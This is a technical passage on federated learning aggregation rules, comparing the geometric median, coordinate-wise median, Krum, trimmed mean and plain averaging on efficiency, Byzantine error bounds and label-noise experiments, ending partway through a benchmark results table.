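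### The price on clean data

A rule's efficiency is the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the rule, both measured on clean inputs. The usual test case is Gaussian data, where the mean is the most precise estimate. For a single parameter, the median has an efficiency of $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ when there are many clients. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) describes this as wasting about 36.3% of the data. The median of 100 clean clients is about as precise as the mean of 64, and its typical error is 25% larger than that of the mean of all 100. The coordinate-wise median loses the same share of precision in every parameter, so its efficiency is 0.64 in any dimension.

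The geometric median does better as the dimension grows. If the clean models scatter equally in all directions around a centre, and $R$ is a model's distance from that centre, the standard large-sample theory gives

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{(\mathbb{E}R)^2}{\mathbb{E}(R^2)} = \frac{2}{d}\left(\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac d2\right)}\right)^{2}$$

for Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

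| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The first form of the formula explains the trend. The ratio equals 1 when all models are equally far from the centre, and Gaussian points in high dimensions are all at very nearly the same distance from it. With 100 dimensions, the distances typically vary by about 7% around their average.

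The geometric median's efficiency can be well below 1 even for a model with millions of parameters, because the parameters may vary together. *The spatial distribution in infinite dimensional spaces and related quantiles and depths* (2014) calculates the efficiency for random curves, which have infinitely many dimensions. It falls from 0.923 for very jagged curves to 0.718 for smooth ones, which is lower than for two independent coordinates. Smooth curves vary mostly in a few directions. If client updates do too, the geometric median will lose more precision than their parameter count suggests.

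These figures also assume a fixed dimension and a growing number of clients, whereas a typical round has ten clients and millions of parameters. The 2026 survey *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* notes that the theory for growing dimension has the same structure but needs much more careful control of the approximation error.

### Why high efficiency can mean little protection

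The geometric median weights each model by the inverse of its distance from the median. When the distances are nearly equal, the result is close to the mean. The rule therefore loses little accuracy on clean data, but noisy clients keep most of their influence unless their models are clearly further from the median than those of clean clients.

Suppose that there are many clients, that 30% of them are noisy, and that all clients' models have the same Gaussian scatter in a high-dimensional space. The noisy models share a shift away from the clean centre. The table gives the percentage of this shift that reaches the global model. The first column gives the size of the shift in units of a clean model's typical distance from the centre, and the last column assumes that the shift is the same size in every parameter.

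| Shift | Averaging (%) | Geometric median (%) | Coordinate-wise median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 29.0 | 29.6 |
| 1 | 30 | 26.3 | 28.6 |
| 3 | 30 | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 30 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

When noisy clients shift by as much as the clean clients' own scatter, which would be a large shift, the geometric median removes only about an eighth of the pull that averaging lets through. When the shift is three times the scatter, it removes half. The breakdown point is one half in every row, so it is a poor guide to the effect of moderate deviations by noisy clients.

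The direction of the shift does not affect how much of it the geometric median lets through, but the coordinate-wise median depends on the choice of axes, as Grübel (1996) points out in *Orthogonalization of multivariate location estimators*. If a model has 10,000 parameters and a shift of relative size 1 affects only one of them, the coordinate-wise median lets through about 0.6% of the shift, while the geometric median still lets through 26%. Label errors may fall between this case and a shift spread across all parameters. In softmax regression, a flipped label changes only the parameter blocks of two classes, which should favour the coordinate-wise median if noisy clients confuse the same few classes.

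### What changes when clients hold different data

Heterogeneity moves clean models further apart. A given shift from wrong labels is then smaller relative to the spread of the clean models, which corresponds to a higher row in the table, where the medians remove less. Differences between clean clients can also be skewed, in which case the medians estimate a different point from the mean.

The two medians can give very different results. If three clients send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the coordinate-wise median is $(0,0,0)$, but the geometric median equals the mean, $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. That point is equally far from all three models, and the unit vectors from it toward them sum to zero.

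*Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (Kundu, Wynter and colleagues, 2020) defines each median as the point that minimises a total distance, which helps to explain the gap. The coordinate-wise median minimises total distance along the axes, the sum of the absolute differences in each parameter, which is 3 at the origin and 4 at the mean. The geometric median minimises total straight-line distance, which is 3 at the origin and 2.45 at the mean.

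The geometric median loses this advantage when one client is further from the others. If the first client sends $(3,0,0)$ instead, the mean becomes $(1, 0.33, 0.33)$ and the geometric median is about $(0.40, 0.43, 0.43)$. The first client's contribution to its own parameter is 60% smaller than under averaging, even though its data may be clean. The coordinate-wise median is still the origin, because it leaves a parameter at zero whenever more than half of the clients do.

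Similar clients also commonly form clusters. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that the geometric median is then a compromise that may match no client's update. This can happen with three or more clusters, but the mean is a compromise too. With two tight clusters holding 60% and 40% of the clients, the geometric median lies in the larger cluster and the smaller one has little effect on it, while averaging gives the smaller cluster 40% of the weight.

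Krum has a similar problem, since it favours clients whose updates have close neighbours. *SpectralKrum* attributes Krum's weakness on heterogeneous data to the assumption that clean updates cluster tightly. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) attributes it to the assumption that all clients' data follow the same distribution.

Training can collapse even when no client is corrupted. Kundu and colleagues saw this when several parties jointly trained a model to manage financial portfolios. Replacing each party's model with the combined one caused large jumps in the parameters, and training failed under RFA, the coordinate-wise median and FedAvg. Because FedAvg failed too, the result is stronger evidence against forcing very different clients to share one model than against the medians.

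### Error guarantees against Byzantine clients

A finite breakdown bound leaves open how accurate the trained model will be. The first guarantees assume that every client draws its data from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues split the $K$ clients into $B$ equal batches, average the gradients within each batch and take the geometric median of the batch averages. For strongly convex problems, which have a single well-defined optimum, the error is of order

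$$\sqrt{\frac{dB}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the total number of examples and $B$ must be greater than $2f$. With no corrupted clients, the server can choose $B = 1$, which is ordinary averaging with its usual error of $\sqrt{d/N}$. More batches tolerate more bad clients at the price of a larger bound.

When at least a quarter of the clients are corrupted, the only equal split that satisfies $B > 2f$ is one client per batch. The rule is then the plain geometric median, and its bound is the error expected from training on a single client's data. This bound is far too pessimistic for clean Gaussian data, where the geometric median is nearly as precise as the mean. Chen and colleagues suspect that the trade-off comes from their proof and may not be fundamental.

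Yin and colleagues obtain a sharper result for the coordinate-wise median. If each client holds $n$ examples and a share $\delta$ of the clients is Byzantine, the error is of order

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}} + \frac1n,$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and the dimension. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the first two terms. The third term comes from skewness, since the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. It remains when $\delta = 0$, so it is a clean-client cost. The trimmed mean avoids it, but needs stronger assumptions about extreme gradients and an upper limit on $\delta$ that the server knows in advance.

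The third term depends on how the data are divided. With 50,000 examples, the second term is about 0.0045 however many clients share them. If ten clients hold 5,000 examples each, the third term is a negligible 0.0002. If 1,000 clients hold 50 each, it is 0.02 and dominates. It shrinks as $n$ grows because a client's average gradient becomes less skewed as it covers more examples. Permanent differences between clients don't average out this way, so they can keep the median and mean apart however much data each client has.

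The theorem also requires a term of at least about $\sqrt{d/K}$ to stay below one half, which takes more than four clients per parameter. Real federations rarely meet this condition. ResNet-18 has 11.2 million parameters, so it would need about 45 million clients in a round. The theorem explains where errors come from, but its guarantee does not apply to a neural network trained with ten clients.

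The error can also depend directly on the dimension $d$, because small errors in many separate parameters add up to a large total error. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if the only assumption is that the variance in any direction is at most $\sigma^2$, the coordinate-wise median's error can grow as $\sigma\sqrt{\delta d}$. The best estimators for high-dimensional data achieve $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$.

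Allouah and colleagues allow heterogeneous clients and compare the rules on one scale. They call a rule robust with coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every set $S$ of $K-f$ inputs that might be the clean ones,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_K) - \bar x_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i - \bar x_S\rVert^2 .$$

Here $F$ is the rule's output and $\bar x_S$ is the mean of the models in $S$. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the clean variance summed over all parameters. This sum already grows with the dimension $d$, so coefficients without $d$ do not contradict the previous result.

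They prove a coefficient of $4\left(1+\frac{f}{K-2f}\right)^2$ for both medians, $6\left(1+\frac{f}{K-2f}\right)$ for a slight variant of Krum, and $\frac{6f}{K-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{K-2f}\right)$ for the trimmed mean. No rule can have a coefficient below $\frac{f}{K-2f}$. For ten clients this gives:

| Rule | $f=0$ | $f=1$ | $f=3$ | $f=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either median | 4 | 5.1 | 12.3 | 36 |
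| Krum variant | 6 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 36 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 2 |

Averaging has a coefficient of 0 at $f=0$ and no finite coefficient for $f>0$, but its error is still bounded when wrong labels can make clients deviate only by a limited amount. The coefficients for the medians and Krum are only proven upper bounds, so the medians' higher coefficient at $f=4$ does not prove that they are worse than Krum there.

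The coefficient $\kappa$ matters for training because it multiplies the heterogeneity. If the server takes one full gradient step per round, the squared length of the clean clients' average gradient is eventually at most $4\kappa G^2$, plus a term that vanishes with more rounds. Here $G^2$ bounds the average squared distance between the clean clients' gradients and their mean. When all clean clients have the same gradients, $G = 0$ and any rule with a finite coefficient reaches a point where the average gradient is zero.

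### Results from 2025 and 2026 on the two medians

Recent theory has mostly studied servers that combine a median with another safeguard, or settings with no server. In *Coordinate-Wise Median in Byzantine Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues study when the aggregated model stays within the range of the clean values for every parameter. One of their algorithms picks the most tightly grouped $K-f$ models and takes their coordinate-wise median. They prove that its result stays within that range if fewer than a third of clients are Byzantine.

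This is a weaker guarantee than that of the plain median, which stays in the box for any share of bad clients below one half when the server has all the models. Suppose three clean clients send 0, 10 and 20 and two bad ones send 21. The tightest group of three is 20, 21 and 21, and its median of 21 is outside the clean range. The median of all five values is 20, which is inside it. Selecting by distance before taking a median can therefore make the result less robust. Their second algorithm, which uses boxes instead of a selected group, restores the limit of one half.

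*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) studies clients that exchange gradients without a server. It measures how close an algorithm gets to the geometric median of the clean clients, relative to how close any algorithm could get. Krum has no finite bound on this measure. The paper's own algorithm stays within a factor of $2\sqrt d$, but this guarantee is loose because the factor is about 6,700 for ResNet-18. The algorithm also considers every group of $K-f$ clients, which means 120 groups for ten clients and $f = 3$, but about $3\times10^{25}$ for 100 clients and $f = 30$.

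### Coefficients when no client is corrupted

At $f = 0$, the proven coefficients of the medians and Krum stay above zero, while the trimmed mean's falls to zero. These formulas alone do not show that the medians and Krum do worse than the trimmed mean when every client is clean. Allouah and colleagues prove that the coefficients of the medians and Krum cannot fall below $1/3$, but their proof relies on at least one corrupted client to break a near-tie between two groups of clean clients, so it does not cover $f = 0$.

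The coordinate-wise median, Krum and the geometric median can all miss the mean even when no client is corrupted. In the three-client example, the squared distance from the coordinate-wise median to the mean is half the variance, so its coefficient must be at least 0.5. Krum has to return one of the three models, so its ratio of squared distance to variance is 1. The geometric median equals the mean in that example, but if three clients send 0 and two send 1, both medians are 0 while the mean is 0.4, which gives a ratio of 0.67.

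The rules can't be as far from the mean as the coefficients of 4 and 6 allow. The distance from the geometric median to the mean is at most the models' average distance from the geometric median. Because the geometric median minimises the total distance to the models, that average is no more than their average distance from the mean, which is at most the standard deviation. The true coefficient is therefore at most 1. The same argument works for the coordinate-wise median, one parameter at a time. Krum's variant with $f=0$ picks the model closest to the mean, which also lies within one standard deviation of it.

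A positive coefficient therefore means that harmful clean inputs exist, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Distance between models also doesn't translate directly into lost accuracy, which has to be measured in experiments without corrupted clients. On symmetric data, both medians estimate the same centre as the mean, and the drawback is lower precision, which efficiency measures.

The trimmed mean's zero applies at $f=0$, where the rule trims nothing and is the same as averaging. This limits how reassuring the zero is, because a server rarely knows $f$. If the server prepares for three bad clients out of ten and all ten are clean, it still discards six of the ten values of every parameter, the three largest and the three smallest.

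Nearest-neighbour mixing, the remedy that Allouah and colleagues propose, has the same limitation. The server replaces each model with the average of its $K-f$ nearest models, itself included, and then applies a median or Krum. The clean-client penalty is zero only if the server sets $f=0$, which makes every mixed model equal the overall mean. After mixing, the clean variance is at most $8f/(K-f)$ times its original value. This bound guarantees a reduction only when fewer than one in nine clients are corrupted, far fewer than in most label-noise experiments.

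Another compromise averages nearby models as usual and limits only the influence of distant ones. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, give each model a weight of $\min\{1, T/\text{distance}\}$, where $T$ is a threshold. The server recomputes the distances after each pass. They motivate this method by saying that the geometric median is inconsistent even without attacks, meaning that more data may not bring it to the right answer, though this applies only to skewed data. When all clients draw from the same distribution, the server doesn't need to know $f$, and the error bound without corrupted clients has the same order as averaging's, up to logarithmic factors.

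RFA's weights already have this form, with the smoothing constant $\nu$ in place of $T$. At $10^{-6}$, $\nu$ is so small that almost every model counts as distant. Raising it to the typical distance between clean models and their centre would turn RFA into the rule of Zhao and colleagues, which equals averaging whenever all the models lie within that distance of the centre.

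## When averaging has the smaller error bound under wrong labels

Averaging has no finite error guarantee when even one client is Byzantine, because that client can send anything. This result does not carry over to clients with wrong labels, which cannot send arbitrary messages. Peng and colleagues accounted for this limit in a 2024 analysis and found that averaging has a smaller error bound than the robust rules if the clients' data differ enough. The 2024 version covers clients that send full gradients. A longer version, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, covers clients that send momenta, which are running averages of gradients computed on random examples.

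### The four quantities

A training round here is a single step: each client $k$ returns a gradient $g_k$ at the current model $x$, and the server moves the model against the aggregate. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the clean clients, which is the direction the server would like to know. The argument uses four numbers:

- $\delta$ is the share of clients that are noisy.
- $\xi$ and $A$ are, as before, the largest distances from $\bar g$ to a clean client's gradient and to a noisy client's gradient, here at any model $x$.
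- $\rho$, the contraction constant, belongs to the aggregation rule. A rule $F$ is $\rho$-robust if, whatever the noisy clients send,

$$\lVert F(g_1,\dots,g_K) - \bar g\rVert \le \rho \max_{k\ \text{clean}} \lVert g_k - \bar g\rVert .$$

The constant $\rho$ is similar to the coefficient $\kappa$ of Allouah and colleagues, but $\kappa$ uses the average squared distance and $\rho$ uses the largest distance. A rule with coefficient $\kappa$ is therefore $\rho$-robust with $\rho = \sqrt\kappa$.

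### Why $A$ is finite in softmax regression

Block $k$ of an example's softmax gradient is the feature vector $a$ times $p_k - \mathbf 1\{b=k\}$, a number between $-1$ and $1$. The block is therefore never longer than $a$, whatever the label or the model's parameters.

If the features are non-negative, as pixel values are, each block of a client's average gradient is at most as long as the client's mean feature vector $\bar a_k$. With $C$ classes, the whole gradient then has a length of at most $\sqrt C\,\lVert\bar a_k\rVert$. Since $A$ is a distance between two gradients of this kind, Peng and colleagues obtain

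$$A \le 2\sqrt{C}\,\max_k \lVert \bar a_k\rVert .$$

Non-negativity isn't essential for a finite bound. Without it, a client's gradient is still at most twice as long as its longest feature vector.

The same reasoning gives $\xi$ the same upper bound. For the comparison with averaging, though, $\xi$ must also be large enough. If each clean client holds one class that no other clean client has, the proof gives

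$$\xi \ge \left(1-\tfrac1R\right)\left(1-\tfrac1C\right)\max_{k\ \text{clean}}\lVert\bar a_k\rVert,$$

where $R$ is the number of clean clients. With nine clean clients and ten classes, $\xi$ is at least 0.8 times the longest mean feature vector, while $A$ is at most 6.3 times that length if the noisy client's images are about as bright as the others. The proof therefore allows $A$ to be nearly eight times $\xi$. "The same order", the phrase on which the theoretical comparison relies, is a loose statement here.

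The measured values were much closer together, as one would expect, because a noisy client whose threes are all labelled 6 pushes the model towards "six", just as a clean client with only sixes does.

The noise rate $\varepsilon$ matters too. Suppose the noisy client would lie within $\xi$ of the clean average if its labels were correct, like everyone else. The wrong labels add a shift of at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\,a_{\max}$, where $a_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector, so

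$$A \le \xi + \sqrt2\,\varepsilon\, a_{\max}.$$

The ratio $A/\xi$ should be near or below 1 when few of the client's labels are wrong, and it can be large when many are wrong and the clean clients are similar.

### From a bounded shift to a bounded error

The average of all the gradients differs from $\bar g$ by $\delta$ times the difference between the mean noisy gradient and $\bar g$, so its error is at most $\delta A$. A $\rho$-robust rule has error at most $\rho\xi$ by definition. The rest of the proof is the same for both.

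Let $f$ be the clean clients' average loss, so that $\bar g = \nabla f(x)$, and let $e_t$ be the error of the aggregate at step $t$. If the gradient of $f$ changes at a limited rate and the step size $\gamma$ is small enough, each step satisfies

$$f(x_{t+1}) \le f(x_t) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\nabla f(x_t)\rVert^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert e_t\rVert^2 .$$

The loss keeps falling as long as the true gradient is longer than the error. Adding up $T$ steps gives

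$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\nabla f(x_t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2\,(f(x_0)-f^*)}{\gamma T} + \max_t\lVert e_t\rVert^2,$$

where $f^*$ is a lower bound on the loss. The first term vanishes with more training. What remains is of order $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule and $\delta^2A^2$ for averaging. The published theorems have larger constants, 10 in the conference version and 15 in the journal version, but each theorem pair uses the same constant for both kinds of rule, so it cancels in the comparison.

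The journal version needs momentum because its clients compute gradients on random examples. Without momentum, this randomness leaves additional errors of order $\rho^2\sigma^2$ and $\delta^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of a single-example gradient within a client. With momentum and suitable step sizes, these errors shrink towards zero as training continues.

The bound for averaging holds for any $\delta$ below 1, while no rule can be $\rho$-robust once half of the clients are noisy. The averaging bound also overstates the error when noisy clients err in different directions. For example, three noisy clients with equally large shifts at right angles to one another move the average only 58% as far as three with shifts of that size in the same direction.

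### An error that no rule can avoid

Suppose nine clients send the same gradient and the tenth sends a different one. The tenth client may have noisy labels, or it may have clean labels and unusual data while one of the nine has noisy labels. The server takes the same step in both cases, although the correct steps differ.

Peng and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. For any algorithm whose output doesn't depend on which clients are the noisy ones, there are cases where the average squared gradient stays at or above

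$$\frac{\delta^2\min\{A^2,\xi^2\}}{8}.$$

Essentially every practical rule meets the condition. Distance-aware aggregation meets it because the clients hold the same labelled data in both cases and would report the same losses to the detection stage. A server would need outside information, such as trusted examples of its own, to avoid the bound.

When $A \le \xi$, the lower bound is proportional to $\delta^2A^2$, as is averaging's upper bound. The paper calls averaging order-optimal in this sense. The constant is 1/8 in the lower bound and 15 in the upper bound, so the two can differ by a factor of up to 120. The conference version had a narrower result, a lower bound of order $\delta^2\xi^2$ that applied only to averaging and $\rho$-robust rules.

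### Where the threshold lies

Averaging has the smaller bound when $\delta A < \rho\xi$, or equivalently when

$$\frac{A}{\xi} < \frac{\rho}{\delta}.$$

A version of the two-case argument also shows that $\rho$ must be at least $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when up to a third of the clients are noisy, and at least 1 when more are. Averaging therefore has a smaller bound than every $\rho$-robust rule if $A/\xi$ is below 1.25 with 10% of clients noisy, 1.67 with 20% and 2.5 with 30%. The threshold peaks at 3 when a third are noisy and falls to 2.5 at 40%.

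The actual rules have larger proven constants, so averaging has the smaller bound over a wider range. Peng and colleagues work out $\rho$ for the trimmed mean, FABA and centred clipping. FABA repeatedly discards the gradient furthest from the mean of those remaining. Centred clipping starts from a reference point, caps the length of each gradient's difference from that point, and averages the results. The medians' row in the table follows from the coefficients of Allouah and colleagues. The last two columns give, for ten clients, the value of $A/\xi$ below which averaging has the smaller bound.

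| Rule | Proven $\rho$ | Order of the remaining error | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible $\rho$ | $\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}$ | $\frac{\delta^2\xi^2}{(1-2\delta)^2}$ | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| FABA | $\frac{2\delta}{1-3\delta}$ | $\frac{\delta^2\xi^2}{(1-3\delta)^2}$ | 2.9 | 20 |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{3\delta\sqrt R}{1-2\delta}$ | $\frac{\delta^2\xi^2}{(1-2\delta)^2}$ | 11.3 | 19.8 |
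| Centred clipping | $\sqrt{24\delta}$ | $\delta\xi^2$ | 15.5 | 8.9 |
| Either median | $\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$ | $\frac{(1-\delta)^2\xi^2}{(1-2\delta)^2}$ | 22.5 | 11.7 |

The remaining error for the trimmed mean is as the paper's summary gives it, without the factor $R$ that the proven $\rho$ would imply.

These comparisons are between upper bounds, and a rule with a larger bound can still have a smaller error. With 10% of clients noisy, the proof for centred clipping sets the maximum length at six times the largest distance between a clean gradient and the clean average. If the noisy gradient lies within five times that distance, the rule shortens nothing and returns the mean. Its error then equals averaging's, yet for $A = \xi$ its proven bound on the aggregate's error is more than 15 times as large. At least in this range, averaging's advantage of a factor of $\delta$ over centred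 clipping is therefore only in the proven bounds.

Averaging can also have a smaller error than the geometric median when $A/\xi$ is above the threshold. This happens in the five-client example with $d=2$, where $A/\xi$ is 2 and the threshold for 20% noisy clients is 1.67.

### Experiments with one noisy client in ten

The main experiments use ten clients, one of them noisy. Peng and colleagues train softmax regression and a small two-layer network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The noisy client either replaces each label $b$ with $9-b$ (static flipping) or uses the label to which the current global model assigns the lowest probability (dynamic flipping). The experiments compare averaging with the trimmed mean, FABA, centred clipping and LFighter, a defence against label flipping that clusters the clients' gradients and discards the smaller, denser cluster.

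The results depend on how the data are split:

- When all clients have the same class mix, averaging was visibly worse than the other rules for softmax regression on MNIST. This is what the theory would predict, since $\xi$ is small and $A/\xi$ is large. The conference version instead reported that all the rules did well in this test. For the neural networks, nearly all the rules came close to training without wrong labels.
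- Under a Dirichlet split with parameter 1, FABA and LFighter were best for softmax regression. On CIFAR-10, averaging, FABA and LFighter were about equally good, and the trimmed mean did badly under dynamic flipping.
- When each client held a single class, averaging was best in every test, though every rule fell short of training without wrong labels.

With two or three noisy clients instead of one, averaging was still generally the best rule for the neural networks in the single-class setting.

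That setting is unusually favourable to averaging because the noisy client holds the only examples of its class, which the bounds don't take into account. A server that identified and excluded this client would still have no correctly labelled examples of that digit, so it could reach only about 90% accuracy on ten roughly balanced classes. Excluding the noisy client therefore gains little, and excluding a clean client by mistake would remove the only examples of another class.

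### The grid over heterogeneity and flipping probability

A more informative experiment varies both heterogeneity and the probability that the noisy client flips a label. It uses the two-layer network on MNIST with static flipping and Dirichlet splits, again with one noisy client in ten. The table shows averaging's accuracy minus the best accuracy among the four other rules, in percentage points. Each column is a flipping probability, and heterogeneity increases down the rows.

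| Dirichlet parameter | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.12 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| 1 | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.30 | −0.36 | −0.29 | −0.09 |
| 0.1 | +0.03 | +1.10 | +1.50 | −0.05 | −1.55 | −11.22 |
| 0.05 | +1.51 | +1.56 | +1.95 | +0.75 | −1.93 | −8.11 |
| 0.03 | +1.27 | +1.15 | +1.25 | +1.68 | +4.80 | −10.84 |
| 0.01 | +2.92 | +2.76 | +2.80 | +3.17 | +0.77 | +2.27 |

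Averaging is best in 21 of the 36 cells, and it stays best up to higher flipping probabilities when the clients differ more. The bound $A \le \xi + \sqrt2\,\varepsilon\,a_{\max}$ suggests the same pattern. A smaller grid in the conference version also shows it, with averaging best at every flipping probability for a Dirichlet parameter of 0.001 and up to a probability of 0.7 for a parameter of 0.1.

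For flipping probabilities up to 0.6, averaging is either best or within 0.4 points of the best rule. This comparison favors the other rules because it picks the best of the four after the results are known. Human annotators and web scraping typically produce noise rates of about 40% or less, so these results give little reason to replace averaging when one client in ten is noisy. When nearly all of that client's labels are wrong, averaging trails the best rule by 8 to 11 points in three cells. Each cell reports one accuracy with no measure of spread, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

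FABA sometimes did better when more labels were wrong. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, its accuracy fell from 94.0% without flipping to 90.0% at a flipping probability of 0.6, then rose to 94.3% at 0.8. This is probably because FABA discards whichever client is furthest away, which is a clean client with unusual data when flipping is moderate and the noisy client only when enough labels are wrong.

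The grid also includes runs without any wrong labels, which makes it possible to separate the two reasons a rule can score badly. These are the accuracies in the most heterogeneous row, in percent:

| Rule | No labels flipped | All labels flipped | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 94.6 | 85.1 | 9.5 |
| Centred clipping | 91.6 | 82.8 | 8.9 |
| FABA | 86.8 | 77.3 | 9.5 |
| LFighter | 86.8 | 81.6 | 5.2 |
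| Trimmed mean | 80.1 | 72.6 | 7.5 |

Averaging lost at least as much accuracy to the flipped labels as any other rule did. It still had the highest final accuracy because the other rules were already 3 to 14 points behind it on entirely clean data. The paper's title calls the mean aggregator "more robust", but its advantage in this row comes from its higher accuracy on clean data. With a Dirichlet parameter of 5, the gap on clean data was at most 0.6 points for any rule, so averaging had almost no such advantage.

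### Do the results carry over to the medians?

These experiments include neither the geometric median nor the coordinate-wise median. The trimmed mean is the closest substitute for the coordinate-wise median. With ten clients and one assumed noisy, it averages the middle eight values of each parameter, while the median averages the middle two. If discarding two of the ten values caused a 14-point drop on very heterogeneous clean data, discarding eight may well cause a larger one, but that is a guess.

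There is some direct evidence on the geometric median. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to learning without a server, where each client exchanges models with its neighbours in a network and combines what it receives. The paper adds the geometric-median method RFA to the comparison, again with one noisy client in ten and static flipping.

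The most relevant test uses a densely connected network, because such a network is close to having a server. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with a 34-layer image classifier, averaging came a close second to RFA, which uses the geometric median, when the clients held different classes. It did worse than the robust rules when the clients had the same class mix or differed only mildly. With two and then three noisy clients, and still with different classes on each client, averaging remained among the top three of eight rules. Averaging therefore performs well under strong heterogeneity, but this experiment doesn't show it beating the geometric median.

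RFA's accuracy dropped sharply in another test, where the clients were connected in a line and the noisy client separated the clean ones. This failure has little relevance to federated learning. In a sparse network, noisy clients can make up a larger share of one client's neighbours than of the whole federation. In the paper's analysis, the error bound for the best robust rules grows with that local share, while the bound for averaging grows with the overall share. With a server, the two shares are equal, so averaging loses this particular advantage.

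### Do they carry over to several local epochs?

In all these experiments, the participants combine their work after every gradient step, whereas FedAvg clients usually take many steps between rounds. Participants in the 2026 paper exchange models, but averaging models after a single step from a common starting model is the same as averaging gradients.

Part of the argument still holds after this change. In softmax regression, each full-gradient step of size $\eta$ moves a client's model by at most $\eta\sqrt C\,\lVert\bar a_k\rVert$, so $E$ steps move it by at most $E$ times as much. A noisy client's model therefore still deviates by a limited amount. But the error theorems do not follow, because after several local steps the clean clients' average update no longer points along the gradient of their average loss. The ratio $A/\xi$ could also rise or fall as the local models drift apart.

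Neural networks add another uncertainty. The theorems cover them if $A$ and $\xi$ are finite at every possible model, but Peng and colleagues measured these quantities only at the models reached in their training runs. Longer local training would give a network time to memorise its wrong labels and would lead to models that they did not measure.

### Related evidence on generalization

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) also supports the distinction between wrong data and Byzantine behaviour, in this case for generalization, which is how well a model's performance on its training data carries over to new data. The bound for robust training grows with $\sqrt\kappa$ under Byzantine failures and with $f/(K-f)$ under data poisoning, where $f$ of the $K$ clients have bad data but follow the protocol.

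With the smallest possible $\kappa$ and ten clients, these factors are 0.35 and 0.11 for one corrupted client, and 0.87 and 0.43 for three. Experiments tend to compare near-optimal Byzantine attacks with rather weak poisoning attacks, which would exaggerate the difference in practice, but the paper argues that this cannot explain the whole gap. The result concerns robust rules under two kinds of corruption, so it strengthens the case against treating noisy clients as Byzantine but doesn't rank averaging against either median.

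## Benchmarks that run the rules under the same label noise

*FNBench* is much closer to ordinary federated training than the label-poisoning experiments are. Jiang and colleagues ran eighteen methods on the same data splits with the same kinds of wrong labels. Five of the methods differ only in how the server combines the models: FedAvg, the coordinate-wise median (called Median in the tables), the geometric median (RFA), the trimmed mean and Krum.

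### Set-up

Ten of the federation's 100 clients take part in each round, and each makes five passes over its data in batches of 64 examples. Training lasts 120 rounds for most of the image models and 60 for the text models. The score is F1 on clean test data, averaged over the last ten rounds and three random seeds.

In the synthetic-noise tests, the noise rate rises linearly across clients to a maximum of 40% or 80%, so 20% or 40% of all labels are wrong, respectively. With ten classes and symmetric noise at 80%, a fifth of each class's examples keep the right label and about 9% go to each wrong class. Pairflip noise stops at 40%, so most labels in each class are still correct. Even the noisiest clients therefore push the model weakly towards the right answers, which probably helps averaging.

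Jiang and colleagues test one split of the data into shards and two splits by Dirichlet draws, with parameters 1.0 and 0.5. With the shard split, each client gets five shards on CIFAR-10, covering about four of the ten classes, and 20 shards on CIFAR-100, covering about 18 of the 100 classes.

The benchmark runs Krum and the trimmed mean with the share of bad clients set to 30%. No value is obviously right, because almost every client has some wrong labels.

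### Results with synthetic noise

Each dataset has twelve settings, from three splits and four noise patterns. The table shows F1 in percent for ten of the 24 settings.

| Data and split | Noise | Averaging | Median | RFA | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shards | Symmetric, to 40% | 60.09 | 56.39 | 60.62 | 20.33 |
| CIFAR-10, shards | Symmetric, to 80% | 38.66 | 43.65 | 40.17 | 15.31 |
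| CIFAR-10, shards | Pairflip, to 40% | 54.33 | 38.23 | 54.27 | 13.77 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 1.0 | Symmetric, to 80% | 54.15 | 56.03 | 54.32 | 25.81 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | Symmetric, to 80% | 44.47 | 47.52 | 46.10 | 19.56 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | Mixed, to 40% | 66.94 | 65.37 | 63.88 | 19.79 |
| CIFAR-100, shards | Symmetric, to 40% | 32.33 | 11.03 | 33.03 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-100, shards | Symmetric, to 80% | 20.45 | 5.99 | 19.52 | 1.21 |
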